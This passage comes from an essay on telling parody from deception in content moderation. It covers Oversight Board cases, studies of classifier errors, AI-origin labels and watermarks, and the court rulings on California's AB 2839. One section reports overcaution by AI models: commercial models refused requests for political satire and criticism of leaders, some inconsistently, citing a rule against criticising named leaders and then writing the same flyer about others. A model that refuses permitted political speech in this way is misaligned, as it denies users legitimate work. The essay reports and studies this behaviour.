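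Facebook allowed people to repeat hate speech in order to condemn it, but argued that the sweating figure could be either condemning or embracing the statements. A majority of the Board disagreed, because people usually make this meme to expose a contradiction, and the majority knew that the Turkish government denied the genocide while justifying the killings. The user had also added a "thinking face" emoji, which people often use sarcastically. The minority thought the user might really agree with the statements.

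The majority's reading seems much more likely, since someone who agreed with both statements would have little reason to present them as a painful choice. But the argument depends on knowing the meme and Turkey's position, and neither can be learned from the picture. Facebook had dropped a broader exception for humour earlier that year, and told the Board that defining what people find funny "was not operational" at its scale. It kept the narrower satire exception, which it had not yet published.

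Automation can repeat a mistake like this many times. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a drawing that reworked the crest of Colombia's police to show officers beating someone on the ground. A reviewer wrongly added the image to a bank of forbidden content, and Meta's software then removed identical copies across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 won. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board took up the case. The user whose case reached the Board had lost their appeal, although only three people had viewed their post in the 16 months it was up.

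### Repeating a claim to reject it

Language models have made similar mistakes in tests. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, studied replies that challenge hate speech or misinformation. These replies often repeat the claim they reject. Someone who writes that a vaccine is an experimental gene therapy uses the claim, while someone who writes that this claim is inaccurate only mentions it.

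The researchers asked models to distinguish texts that used hateful or false statements from texts that only mentioned them. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When they asked it instead whether each text was itself hateful or misinformation, it wrongly flagged 9% of the replies to hate speech and 10% of the replies to misinformation. These errors were more than three times as common among the replies where it had confused use and mention.

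GPT-4 flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and only 10% of the others, even though quotation marks show that the words belong to someone else. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people tend to quote word for word when the original is more extreme. The group with quotation marks was probably small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. Parody is also harder to classify than counterspeech, because a deadpan parodist repeats the claim as if they believed it, without the explicit disagreement (such as "that is false") found in counterspeech.

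### Reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* tested whether eight language-model systems, four general and four made for moderation, could tell derogatory slurs from reclaimed ones, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. It used Perspective API, an older toxicity-scoring service, as a baseline. The test had 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the relevant community.

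The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation beat that, and only after the researchers gave them definitions. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, although its makers built it mainly to check conversations with chatbots.

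The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The explanations used more words from the prompt, such as "pride" and "camaraderie". One of these words, "reclamatory", even became one of the most distinctive terms in explanations of why a post was derogatory. Some systems made better decisions, but most of the labels that Llama 3 and WildChat changed went from right to wrong.

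The people labelling the posts had to assume that the author belonged to the group in question. The first prompt didn't tell the models to assume this, but the second did. Missing context may therefore explain some of the early disagreement, and adding that context, rather than the definitions, may explain some of the later improvement.

The researchers expect the same failures wherever a phrase depends on the speaker's relationship to a community. Parody fits that description only partly, because anyone can write a parody, whereas reclaiming a slur depends on who the speaker is. A model can also flag a slur on sight, and much the same is true of "We must burn her!" But a realistic fake of a politician may contain no alarming words, and a system that looks for them would let it through whatever its purpose. The error rates for slurs therefore can't be used as estimates for parody. The more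 general lesson, that a definition doesn't tell a model who posted something or why, probably does apply to parody.

### When an AI model refuses to write it

An AI model can also block satire by refusing to write it. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it, even though every request came from Australia. Some models said they had a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles.

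The Oversight Board's *Prompt Refusal Rates By Model, Violent Material Prompts Only* (2026) reports that models largely refused requests for material that satirises or justifies violence, whatever the country. These requests are closer to parody than requests for flyers and poems, which can criticise without being parody. A request for the Bee's witch story could be among them. But some of these refusals may have been right, because justifying violence is different from joking about it.

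SpeechMap, a project that tests whether models will write controversial material, found that xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% for compliance when it reasoned before answering and 62.6% when it didn't. The requests covered contentious speech in general, so the scores may differ for satire of public figures. A high score also isn't evidence of good judgement about parody, since a model that wrote every deception requested would score 100%.

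### Satire as an excuse

Facebook and Instagram say they reduce the reach and earnings of links that fact-checkers rate as misinformation. In a 2022 report by the news agency AFP, published on Thai PBS World, researchers said some sites avoid this by calling their false stories satire. A publisher can keep its advertising income just by adding the word "satire".

Real Raw News, covered in an earlier AFP story in the Malay Mail (2021), published hoaxes about Bill Gates and Tom Hanks. Its disclaimer says that the site contains "humor, parody, and satire" but also that its content is for "informational and educational and entertainment purposes". Readers can't tell from the disclaimer which stories are meant as information, but the publisher can point to it whenever someone complains.

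Other sites republish real political satire without its context. During the 2020 US election campaign, fact-checkers at PolitiFact found more than 100 websites doing this, and called it a common way for misinformers to make money. These sites can produce the hardest case for a classifier, because the satirist and the misinformer may publish the same text.

These examples are several years old and mostly concern written stories, so they may understate what someone can do now with a convincing AI-generated video. Someone can also get approval from an AI model or a moderator by stating a false purpose.

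A platform can't simply distrust everyone who says they were joking, because so many people say it. After the "Two Buttons" decision, Meta let users explain themselves when they appeal. The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board's Impact on Meta* (2024) says that Meta received more than seven million appeals over hate speech in February 2024. Eight in ten of those appealing gave a reason, and one in three of these chose "it was a joke". That is nearly 1.9 million claims in a month. (Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025) gives a similar total but doesn't limit it to hate speech.)

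Spending one minute on each of those claims would take reviewers about 31,000 hours, or a month's work for nearly 200 people. A minute would rarely be enough for the kind of research the Board's majority did on the Turkish flag meme. Many of the claims may also be true but not help the user, because a hateful joke isn't necessarily satire.

Some fact-checkers do not rely on a satire label alone. Lead Stories' *Satire Policy* accepts a false story as satire only if it is funny, it criticises or mocks someone or something, and a reasonable person can tell that it is a joke. A straight-faced hoax with a disclaimer would fail this test, and a very good deadpan parody might fail it too. Lead Stories admits that people differ over what is funny and who is reasonable.

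Missed deceptions are harder to count than wrongful blocks. People whose posts a platform removes have a reason to appeal, and Meta can count how many of them win. Viewers who believe a false story usually don't know they were deceived, and if a moderator accepts the publisher's excuse that the story was satire, the platform will record it as satire. Tests on labelled data, such as the Reddit titles in WISE, count the fake news that a model misses, but those titles didn't come from publishers who were trying to pass as satirists.

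### Why reducing one error tends to increase the other

Gligorić and colleagues tried to stop GPT-4 from flagging people correcting misinformation. They gave it a definition of the difference between use and mention, worked examples, or both plus an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows how these prompts affected each kind of error.

| Instructions to GPT-4 | Corrections wrongly flagged | Misinformation missed |
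|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| With examples | 5.3% | 13.9% |
| With a definition | 7.3% | 10.4% |
| With both and step-by-step reasoning | 4.2% | 10.4% |

Every change reduced the first error and increased the second. The last version had the best balance. It wrongly flagged 60 fewer of every 1,000 corrections than the original did, but missed 24 more of every 1,000 pieces of misinformation. If the two errors are equally bad, this is an improvement unless misinformation is more than about two and a half times as common as corrections, as it may well be on many platforms.

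An exception has this effect because a model applies it to whatever resembles the protected content. A moderator told to be more lenient with posts that look like satire will also be more lenient with deceptions that look like satire. Something similar happened in the test on slurs. When the researchers told ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, that reclaimed language was allowed, its average estimate that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its judgments matched the community's more often overall, but it was at greater risk of missing real abuse.

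If a platform starts accepting the word "satire" without checking, more dishonest publishers will use it. If that abuse makes the platform suspicious of the word, honest satirists will lose posts.

The trade-off isn't fixed, though. The last version in the table flagged fewer corrections than the definition alone, without missing more misinformation. Better reasoning or better information can reduce one error without increasing the other, which moving a threshold can't do.

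Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier separates parody from deception. Suppose a platform handles 10,000 posts, and two classifiers both get the 9,800 easy ones right. The other 200 are 100 convincing parodies and 100 deceptions that claim to be parody. Both classifiers are 99% accurate if one blocks all 200, including every convincing parody, and the other allows all 200, including every deception.

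GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of the replies that defended Jewish people against hate speech, but only about 1% of those that defended women. A company that looked only at the average error rate would not know that replies defending some groups were much more likely to be removed than replies defending others.

### Which error to tolerate

A wrongful block mostly harms the person who posted the parody and the audience that doesn't get to see it. If a deception gets through, it harms the people who believe it and the person it misrepresents, who may never have used the platform.

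One argument for accepting more wrongful blocks is that a satirist can usually appeal, or repost the joke and make its purpose clearer, whereas people who were deceived may never see a correction. The minority in the "Two Buttons" case also thought users should make the effort, by stating their intent when satire isn't obvious and by not leaving it ambiguous whether the target is the Turkish government or the Armenian people.

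The majority replied that satire loses some of its effect if people have to declare what they mean. The argument also depends on appeals that work. The Bee lost its manual review and won only after the story reached the press. It could attract that attention because it was well known, and people had shared the post more than 141,000 times, according to The Washington Times (2020). The Colombian whose cartoon had three views could not expect the same. But nearly everyone else who appealed over that cartoon won, and cases that reach the Board or the news are not a fair sample of appeals.

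Wrongful blocks are also worrying because satire often attacks people with power. The three jokes that Facebook removed mocked a senator, a government and a police force. A platform that removes doubtful satire therefore protects such people from criticism, even if it doesn't intend to.

An essay in The Conversation argues for tolerating the opposite error. It accepts that satire can mislead people, but considers satire's special licence mostly justified by what it contributes to democratic debate. The essay cites Daniel Defoe, who in 1702 published an anonymous pamphlet that seemed to recommend executing or expelling Protestants who dissented from the Church of England. Defoe was a well-known dissenter, so his name on the cover would have revealed the satire. Many readers took the pamphlet seriously, and Defoe was put in the pillory.

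Shannon Poulsen, who studies humour and misinformation, is more concerned about the number of people satire misleads. She told AFP that she finds new examples every day and regards it as a "notable and consequential form of misinformation", although she also thinks that platforms shouldn't treat satire as misinformation. A platform can leave a joke up and let fact-checkers correct it. Boom Live, an Indian fact-checker, corrects satirical stories when many people believe them and they have no adequate disclaimer. Even a correction can cause a dispute. The satirical site Fauxy sent Boom a legal notice for calling one of its stories fake.

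The defence of Defoe also covers only people who are really writing satire, not a site that calls itself satire to keep its advertising income. But a platform that can't tell the two apart has to tolerate both or block both.

The choice is easier when the false claim could do immediate harm. A fake candidate who calls herself a "diversity hire" may mislead some viewers, but they have time to learn that it was a joke, and blocking the video would remove political mockery. If the fake candidate instead announces that election day has moved, people could miss the vote before anyone corrects it. Few parodies need a believable announcement of that kind, so a platform could block such announcements whenever their purpose is unclear and lose very little satire.

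## What a label changes for readers and for classifiers

Platforms would face fewer posts whose purpose is unclear if parodists labelled their work and the labels stayed attached. Kohls labelled his mock Harris advertisement, but Musk shared a copy without the label. Platforms are also adding more AI-origin labels, which they apply when a user declares that AI made the content or when software finds a mark left by an AI tool.

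An AI-origin label can't separate parody from deception. If a parodist and a deceiver clone Harris's voice with the same tool, both videos should carry the same "AI-generated" label, and the label will be correct both times. The absence of a label can't separate them either, because an impressionist can record a parody without AI and a deceiver can repost real footage with a false date.

The same label may still help a viewer, who only has to decide whether to believe the video. Someone who learns that AI produced the voice has a good reason to doubt that Harris spoke the words. The label doesn't help a moderator, who has to work out why someone posted the video.

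### Parody labels and the reader

Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen, two of the researchers who surveyed belief in satirical stories, compared several kinds of warning on inaccurate Facebook posts, including a label identifying the post as humour, a notice that fact-checkers had disputed it, and a warning from other users. People were more likely to recognise a post as false when it was labelled as humour than when fact-checkers had flagged it, according to Ohio State University's summary of the two studies, *Garrett and Poulsen Publish "Flagging Facebook Falsehoods"* (2019).

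Garrett suspects that the humour label worked because it explained why the statement was false. A reader who sees only "disputed by fact-checkers" may think the fact-checkers are biased, whereas "this is a joke" gives the reader little to dispute.

In their article for Nieman Lab, the researchers also report that people were less likely to share stories labelled as satire and considered the source less credible, although they valued the warning. An honest satirist has little reason to mind lower credibility as a news source, but fewer shares matter because a satirical site depends on people passing its jokes on.

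Satirists also complain, as The Onion did in its brief for Novak, that a label ruins the joke. An essay in The Conversation compares a label on Defoe's pamphlet to a laugh track and argues that the labeled pamphlet would have reached only people who already agreed with him. The essay claims a "right to be fooled" because working out whether something is satire is a citizen's job. This objection is reasonable against compulsory labels but weaker against voluntary ones. It also leaves out the person who the audience believes said the invented words.

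In two experiments reported in *I know it's a deepfake* (Lu and Yuan, 2024), 2,808 Americans watched deepfake parodies of politicians taking opposing positions on climate change, with or without an AI disclaimer at the start. The disclaimer affected how well viewers understood the video and whether they recognised it as parody. Understanding and recognition were associated with enjoyment, and with how far viewers discounted the message or argued against it. A disclaimer can therefore change how a joke works, though people also have to understand a parody before they can enjoy it as one.

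A satirist could put the label at the end of the video, after the audience has had time to be fooled. But viewers who stop early would miss it, and anyone reposting the video could cut it out.

### AI-origin labels and the reader

Far more experiments have tested AI-origin labels. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 7,579 Americans in total. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels.

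In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary. If one standard deviation were one point on the study's five-point scale, the label would have lowered the average answer by about a seventh of a point. A "manipulated" label reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations and a "false" label by 0.23. In the second experiment, a label stating both that AI had generated the image and that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

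Software can attach an "AI-generated" label as soon as it finds a mark in the file, but a platform has to judge which posts are deceptive before it can attach a stronger label, such as "could mislead people" or "false". Otherwise, it would put the warning on parody as well.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a somewhat larger direct effect among 877 German Instagram users. Participants saw twelve posts, six of them made or altered with AI, and judged whether the events had really happened. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried labels. The labels made those images seem less authentic by about 0.27 standard deviations, whether they read "AI-generated" or "Misleading". (The text under both labels mentioned AI, which may be why the results were so similar.)

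People who had seen labels on other images found the unlabelled ones slightly more authentic. This effect was about a fifth as large, or roughly 0.05 standard deviations. That is small for one person, but a platform that labels only some fakes would give that small boost to every fake it misses. The same could happen with parody labels. The Conversation's essay warns that hoaxers may thrive once people expect satire to be labelled.

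People also seem to use AI-origin labels as evidence about things the labels don't cover. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in false claims, as intended, but also made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with such images and more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made ones. A deceiver who uses real footage could therefore benefit from these labels.

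Results vary widely between studies. In two experiments on political images, *It Works When It Works* found that labels made people think humans were less involved in making an image, whether or not AI had made it, but did not change how true they thought the image was. The Debrief reports an experiment on science posts, with over 400 participants, in which an AI label made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible. Wittenberg and colleagues had far more participants but used only misleading images, so they couldn't test how a label affects true content.

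A label can also lower trust in content without making it less persuasive. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a nationally representative sample of UK adults rated content about a policy as less accurate when it carried an AI label, but the label had no significant effect on their support for the policy. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) also found that labels did not reduce persuasion among 1,601 Americans. According to PsyPost, 92% of those participants believed the label, so ignoring or distrusting it can't explain the result.

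Political parody is also partly an argument. A viewer who learns that AI made the Harris video may stop believing that she said the words but still agree with the criticism. This is a good result for a platform concerned with deception, because the viewer no longer holds the false belief.

### Viewers who know a video is fake

Some people continue to use a fake video as evidence even after being warned about it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. The video in the first two showed a fictional local official apparently admitting to taking a bribe. The video in the third showed a fictional vegan influencer apparently confessing to eating meat. Before watching, some participants read a specific warning that the video was a deepfake. In the second experiment,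 others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.

The table gives the percentage of participants in the last two experiments who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bribery confession | 86.5 | 62.5 | 47.1 |
| Real bribery confession | 89.7 | 82.1 | 65.8 |
| Fake meat-eating confession | 87.5 | – | 56.0 |
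| Real meat-eating confession | 83.3 | – | 78.9 |

The "real" videos were unedited recordings of actors. When noise covered the incriminating words in the bribery video, only 10.4% of viewers concluded from it that Carter was guilty. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the fake video's influence. In each experiment, about half of the warned viewers who believed the video was fake still relied on it.

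These groups were small, with 34 to 60 people in each cell of the table. The fictional setting could also explain part of the result. Carter doesn't exist, so participants may have treated the confession as part of a story in which he was guilty, much as a film audience accepts what it sees on screen. Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule out explanations like this.

A larger study had a similar result. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) showed UK participants a deepfake video of a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. Their first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of five groups. The warning described the content as "likely to be false", which is more explicit than most AI-origin labels. It accounted for about 13% of the variation in how guilty people thought the politician was,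 a fairly large effect for one sentence. But people who saw the warning and the video still considered the politician guiltier than people who saw no video. This study also used an invented politician.

The findings apply best to parodies that contain a believable factual claim. A confession to bribery could be true even if the video is fake, whereas few people would conclude from a fake advertisement that Harris really calls herself a diversity hire. In a US and Dutch study reported by PsyPost, deepfakes of politicians making bizarre statements mostly didn't fool viewers but still damaged the politicians' reputations. Satirists often intend that damage, so it doesn't by itself show that a parody label has failed.

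The table also shows that telling people the real bribery confession was a deepfake cut its influence from 89.7% to 65.8%. To discredit a genuine recording of a politician, someone could similarly repost it with the word "parody", and a platform that attached the label by mistake would do the same damage.

### How labels get lost

Snopes rates content "Originated as Satire" if it came from a satirical site but was later "stripped of some of its satirical markings, repackaged, and posted elsewhere". How easily content loses its label this way depends mostly on where the label is stored.

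A caption, title or account label, such as X's label for parody accounts, usually survives a direct repost but not an uploaded copy. A mark in the image itself, such as the word "parody" in the corner, stays in the copy unless a user crops it out or covers it.

Metadata are notes stored in the file alongside the picture or sound. The main standard, C2PA, attaches a signed record of how the file was made. The signature makes it hard to alter the record unnoticed but doesn't stop anyone from deleting it. A screen recording has none of the original's metadata, because the recorder creates a new file from what appears on the screen.

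An invisible watermark is a faint pattern that an AI tool adds to the pixels or sound and that the right software can detect. Because the pattern is part of the content, it can survive when a platform removes the metadata, and often when a user crops or records the video. Heavy compression or deliberate editing may still destroy it.

| Label or mark | Repost button | Uploaded copy | Cropped copy | Screen recording |
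|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption or account label | Usually kept | Lost | Lost | Lost unless it was on screen |
| Visible mark | Kept | Kept | Lost if cut out | Kept if on screen |
| Metadata | Depends on the platform | Often removed | Often removed | Lost |
| Invisible watermark | Usually kept | Usually kept | Often kept | Often kept |

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested how platforms handle metadata and watermarks. In September 2026 they generated 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files carried a detectable machine-readable mark. After 24 hours, the platforms had automatically labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59% and X 41%.

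TikTok and YouTube both say they check for C2PA metadata, but neither labelled the files from OpenAI's tools, even though those files contained it. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini. The overall rate is still an improvement on a test from earlier in 2026, cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which Instagram labelled only 14% of uploads from a narrower set of AI tools.

The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could still detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. If a user downloads a labelled video from one of the other platforms and uploads it elsewhere, the next platform may have only a watermark, which it needs the right detector to read.

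Coverage was worse for posts already in circulation. The researchers identified deepfakes in a sample of 500 posts, many about subjects such as war and elections, and found that the platform had applied an AI label to only 33% of those deepfakes. They counted any realistic fake as a deepfake, whatever its creator intended, so the figure probably includes some parody.

All these marks record where content came from, so they wouldn't show why it was made even if they were never lost. A company could put a parody notice into metadata or a watermark, but it would then have to decide whether to believe each user who asked for one.

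### Labels in the 1,000 postings

Suppose again that people post the same clip 900 times as parody and 100 times to deceive, but the system's input now includes whether a posting has a parody label. Parodists label 80% of their postings, and deceivers label 10% of theirs.

That gives 730 labelled postings, of which 10 are deceptive, and 270 unlabelled ones, of which 90 are deceptive. A label lowers the chance of deception from 10% to about 1.4%, and its absence raises it to a third. If the platform blocks everything unlabelled, it wrongly blocks 180 parodies and misses the 10 labelled deceptions.

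That makes 190 mistakes, which is more than the 100 from allowing everything, because even the unlabelled postings are mostly parody. The label is worth using only if a missed deception is worse than a wrongful block. Let c be the harm of one missed deception, with a wrongful block counting as 1. The three policies then cause the following harm:

- Allowing everything costs 100c.
- Blocking everything costs 900.
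- Blocking the unlabelled postings costs 180 + 10c.

Blocking only the unlabelled postings is better than either blanket rule when c is between 2 and 72, which covers a wide range of views about how bad deception is. Allowing everything is better below 2, and blocking everything is better above 72. Without the label, the platform had to switch from allowing everything to blocking everything when c reached 9.

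The range shrinks quickly if deceivers start using the label.

| Deceptions with a parody label | Wrongful blocks | Missed deceptions | Values of c for which blocking the unlabelled is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 10 | 2 to 72 |
| 60% | 180 | 60 | 4.5 to 12 |
| 80% | 180 | 80 | None |

If 80% of deceivers use the label, they use it as often as parodists do, so a tenth of labeled postings and a tenth of unlabeled postings are deceptive. If more than 80% of deceivers used it, the label would be weak evidence of deception.

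More generally, let a be the share of parodies that have a label and b the share of deceptions that do. For this clip, blocking the unlabelled postings is best when c lies between 9(1 − a)/(1 − b) and 9a/b, where 9 is the ratio of parodies to deceptions. This range is empty when a equals b.

An AI-origin label on clips made with the same tool comes close to that case. If platforms attach it to 60% of the parodies and 60% of the deceptions, both limits are 9 and the label doesn't help. But deceivers may remove it more often. If only 30% of their clips still had it, the range would run from about 5 to 18. The label would then be informative only because parodists are less likely to remove it, and a classifier that relied on it would also block parodists whose platform had stripped the label.

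Ordinary reposting does similar damage to parody labels. Suppose half of the labels in the first example are lost as people copy the clip, leaving labels on 40% of parodies and 5% of deceptions. Blocking the unlabelled postings now wrongly blocks 540 postings instead of 180, and the policy is worthwhile only if c is above about 5.7. Most of the additional blocked postings come from fans who left out the word "parody" without meaning to deceive anyone.

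These calculations assume that a labelled deception does as much harm as an unlabelled one. It probably does less if readers notice the label. Suppose a prominent label halves the harm, which is roughly what the specific warning did to the influence of Clark and Lewandowsky's fake bribery video. Blocking unlabelled postings is then best when c is between 9 and 18, even if deceivers label 80% of their postings. The label no longer gives the classifier any evidence about purpose, but the platform can still use it to decide which postings are likely to mislead people.

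A trained classifier may also learn misleading associations from labels. If deceivers rarely wrote "parody" in the training examples, the model will treat the word as evidence that content isn't deceptive, even after deceivers start using it. If most of the deceptions in the training data had an AI watermark and most of the parodies didn't, the model may learn to block AI-made parody. A company would have to keep checking who uses each label and retrain the model as that changes.

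### When a label is informative

A parody label helps a classifier only if parodists use it much more often than deceivers do. That is most likely if the label hurts deceivers more than parodists. A large label across the picture does this without any enforcement, because the parodist loses some surprise and perhaps some shares, while the deceiver loses many of the people who would have believed the video. A satire notice in a website's footer hardly hinders the deceiver at all because few readers see it. A platform that wants to rely on a label should therefore require one that viewers notice, although satirists dislike that kind most.

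The label also has to be hard to remove. Otherwise a deceiver can take a labelled parody and crop out the label, and honest reposts will lose their labels by accident. Platforms could copy a parody label into the file when a user downloads it, as TikTok does with its AI-origin label.

Where labelling disadvantages honest users, a platform may need penalties as well. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models this problem for AI-origin labels. Viewers value labelled content at a fraction f of its quality, which varies between 0 and 1 and averages one half. If a creator hides the use of AI and the platform detects it, viewers reduce the value again by a factor k because they suspect concealment.

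Suppose a post would be worth 100 to its creator without a label, and f and k are both one half. Disclosing AI use leaves the creator with 50. Hiding it leaves 100 if nobody finds out and 25 if the platform does. If the platform catches a share d of hidden cases, hiding is worth 100 − 75d on average, so disclosure is better only if d is above two-thirds. In the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, the four platforms together labelled 61% of uploads, and nobody had tried to remove the marks. On these assumptions, a creator would do better to hide AI use unless the platform added a further penalty, such as a loss of reach or income.

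A penalty for false parody labels is harder to enforce, because detecting an AI watermark doesn't reveal whether the content was meant as parody. The platform needs separate evidence, such as an account's history of calling its stories satire when fact-checkers complain but presenting them as news to its readers. It could then stop accepting parody labels from that account. This would deter a site that had spent years building an audience and depended on it for advertising income, but not someone who could quickly open a new account.

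## Laws that make parody depend on a label

A platform can stop trusting an account that misuses parody labels, but it can't make every parodist use one. Some legislatures have tried to require labels by law. Two days after Kohls posted his mock Harris advertisement, California Governor Gavin Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in such an ad "should be illegal", and on 17 September 2024 he signed two laws on deceptive election media. AB 2839 applied mainly to people who post such media, and AB 2655 to the large platforms that carry it. A federal judge has since ruled against both laws, for different reasons.

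### What AB 2839 required

AB 2839 prohibited knowingly distributing, with malice, an election communication that contained "materially deceptive content". The law defined this as audio or visual media intentionally created or altered digitally so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Minor edits, such as changing the brightness, did not count.

The law covered fakes of a candidate if they were reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered fakes of election officials, elected officials and voting equipment if they were likely to undermine confidence in a result. The ban began 120 days before an election and ended on election day for fakes of candidates and 60 days later for the rest. Candidates, election officials and anyone who had seen the fake could sue anyone who posted or reposted it.

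Satire and parody were exempt only if they carried the notice "This [media] has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody." In a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. The law also prohibited removing the notice or knowingly reposting the video without it.

The size rule was harsh because campaign advertisements often put a name or slogan in huge letters. If a parody's largest caption fits only 12 characters across the screen, the notice would take six lines at that size, more than an ordinary widescreen video can fit. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the notice would cover the entire frame of Kohls's video and make it almost unviewable.

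### California's defence

The California Attorney General argued that most parody didn't need the notice because no reasonable person would believe it, so it wasn't materially deceptive. The state's examples were a video in which Newsom takes the first step on the moon and a *Saturday Night Live* sketch. The state compared its definition to the test in Farah's case against Esquire, under which satire doesn't become a statement of fact just because a few readers are fooled. On this view, the notice was optional, and a parodist unsure about a borderline case could add it for protection.

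The state also had evidence that election fakes can do harm. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them not to vote in the Democratic primary. By March 2025, an online database contained nearly 1,000 political deepfakes.

California's lawyers cited the malice requirement as a further safeguard, but "malice" here meant knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. The requirement therefore protects people who share a fake by mistake but not parodists, who always know that their work is false. A fan who believed Kohls's video and shared it as real would have had a better defence than Kohls.

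The state's expert said corrections can't keep up with political deepfakes, which spread quickly, often through private groups and encrypted messages. He also called them "sticky", meaning they keep influencing people who know they are fake. The state concluded that labelling or debunking a deepfake could not undo the harm of seeing it.

In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, a specific warning removed only about half of a fake confession's influence, which gives some support to the argument that a label can't undo a deepfake's harm. But the argument fits badly with AB 2839's parody exemption. If it is right, labelled parody also does some of that harm, and the law allowed it. California could reply that the label at least prevents the false belief, and that political humour is worth the remaining harm. That is reasonable, but it also suggests that a label might have been enough for other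 deepfakes, which the law did not exempt even when labelled.

### Why the court ruled against it

American courts apply a test called strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its subject or message. The government must show that such a law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. California agreed that its ban had to pass this test.

About two weeks after Newsom signed AB 2839, Judge John Mendez blocked almost all of it with a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. He accepted that California had a strong interest in fair elections, but called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". People harmed by a fake can already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. The usual American remedy for false political speech is counter-speech, which means answering it rather than banning it.

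Mendez treated the parody notice as a separate problem of compelled speech. The Constitution limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. The notice would have made parodists deliver a message they had not chosen, in letters so large that it overwhelmed their own message.

His final judgment for the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, in August 2025, went further and found that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. It also favoured some speakers. Candidates could post fakes of themselves if they added a disclosure, and broadcasters had easier terms than ordinary users. The law did not require proof that a video had fooled or harmed anyone.

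Mendez also found the law too vague. He gave the example of a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might please the candidate's supporters and put off other voters, so its likely effect on the election depends on who watches it. A parodist could not reliably predict that effect, and even the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video.

The plaintiffs' expert cited two examples of counter-speech, the chatbot Grok and Community Notes, X's system for letting users write and rate corrections, and said both were already working at scale. That is fairly weak evidence that a correction will reach voters before an election. But California had the burden of proving that less restrictive methods would fail, and Mendez found that it had not seriously explored them.

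He suggested several narrower laws. The state could limit the ban to speech that actually interferes with voting, or allow only harmed candidates to sue. It could also ban false statements about when, where and how to vote. Software could apply that last option much more easily than AB 2839, because it can compare a claimed election date with the official one without deciding whether the speaker is joking.

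### Whether a smaller notice would have survived

California asked the court to strike out the rule on label size and keep the rest of the parody exemption, but Judge Mendez refused. With the general ban gone, the remaining label requirement would have applied to satire but not to fakes made to deceive.

The requirement for a spoken notice survived a little longer. AB 2839 required audio-only recordings to include a disclosure at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes in between, so a ten-minute recording would have needed six. In October 2024 Mendez called this requirement reasonable and left it in force, although neither side had specifically raised it. In 2025 he struck it down too, because it was part of the rules for candidates who publish fakes of themselves and so singled out one kind of speaker.

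These rulings do not settle whether a state could require a small notice on every realistic election fake, including parodies. In the 2024 order, the court said that labelling requirements "could pass constitutional muster" if they were narrow enough. But in the 2025 judgment, it applied strict scrutiny to the notice and said that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke". That objection applies to any label that viewers notice before they get the joke.

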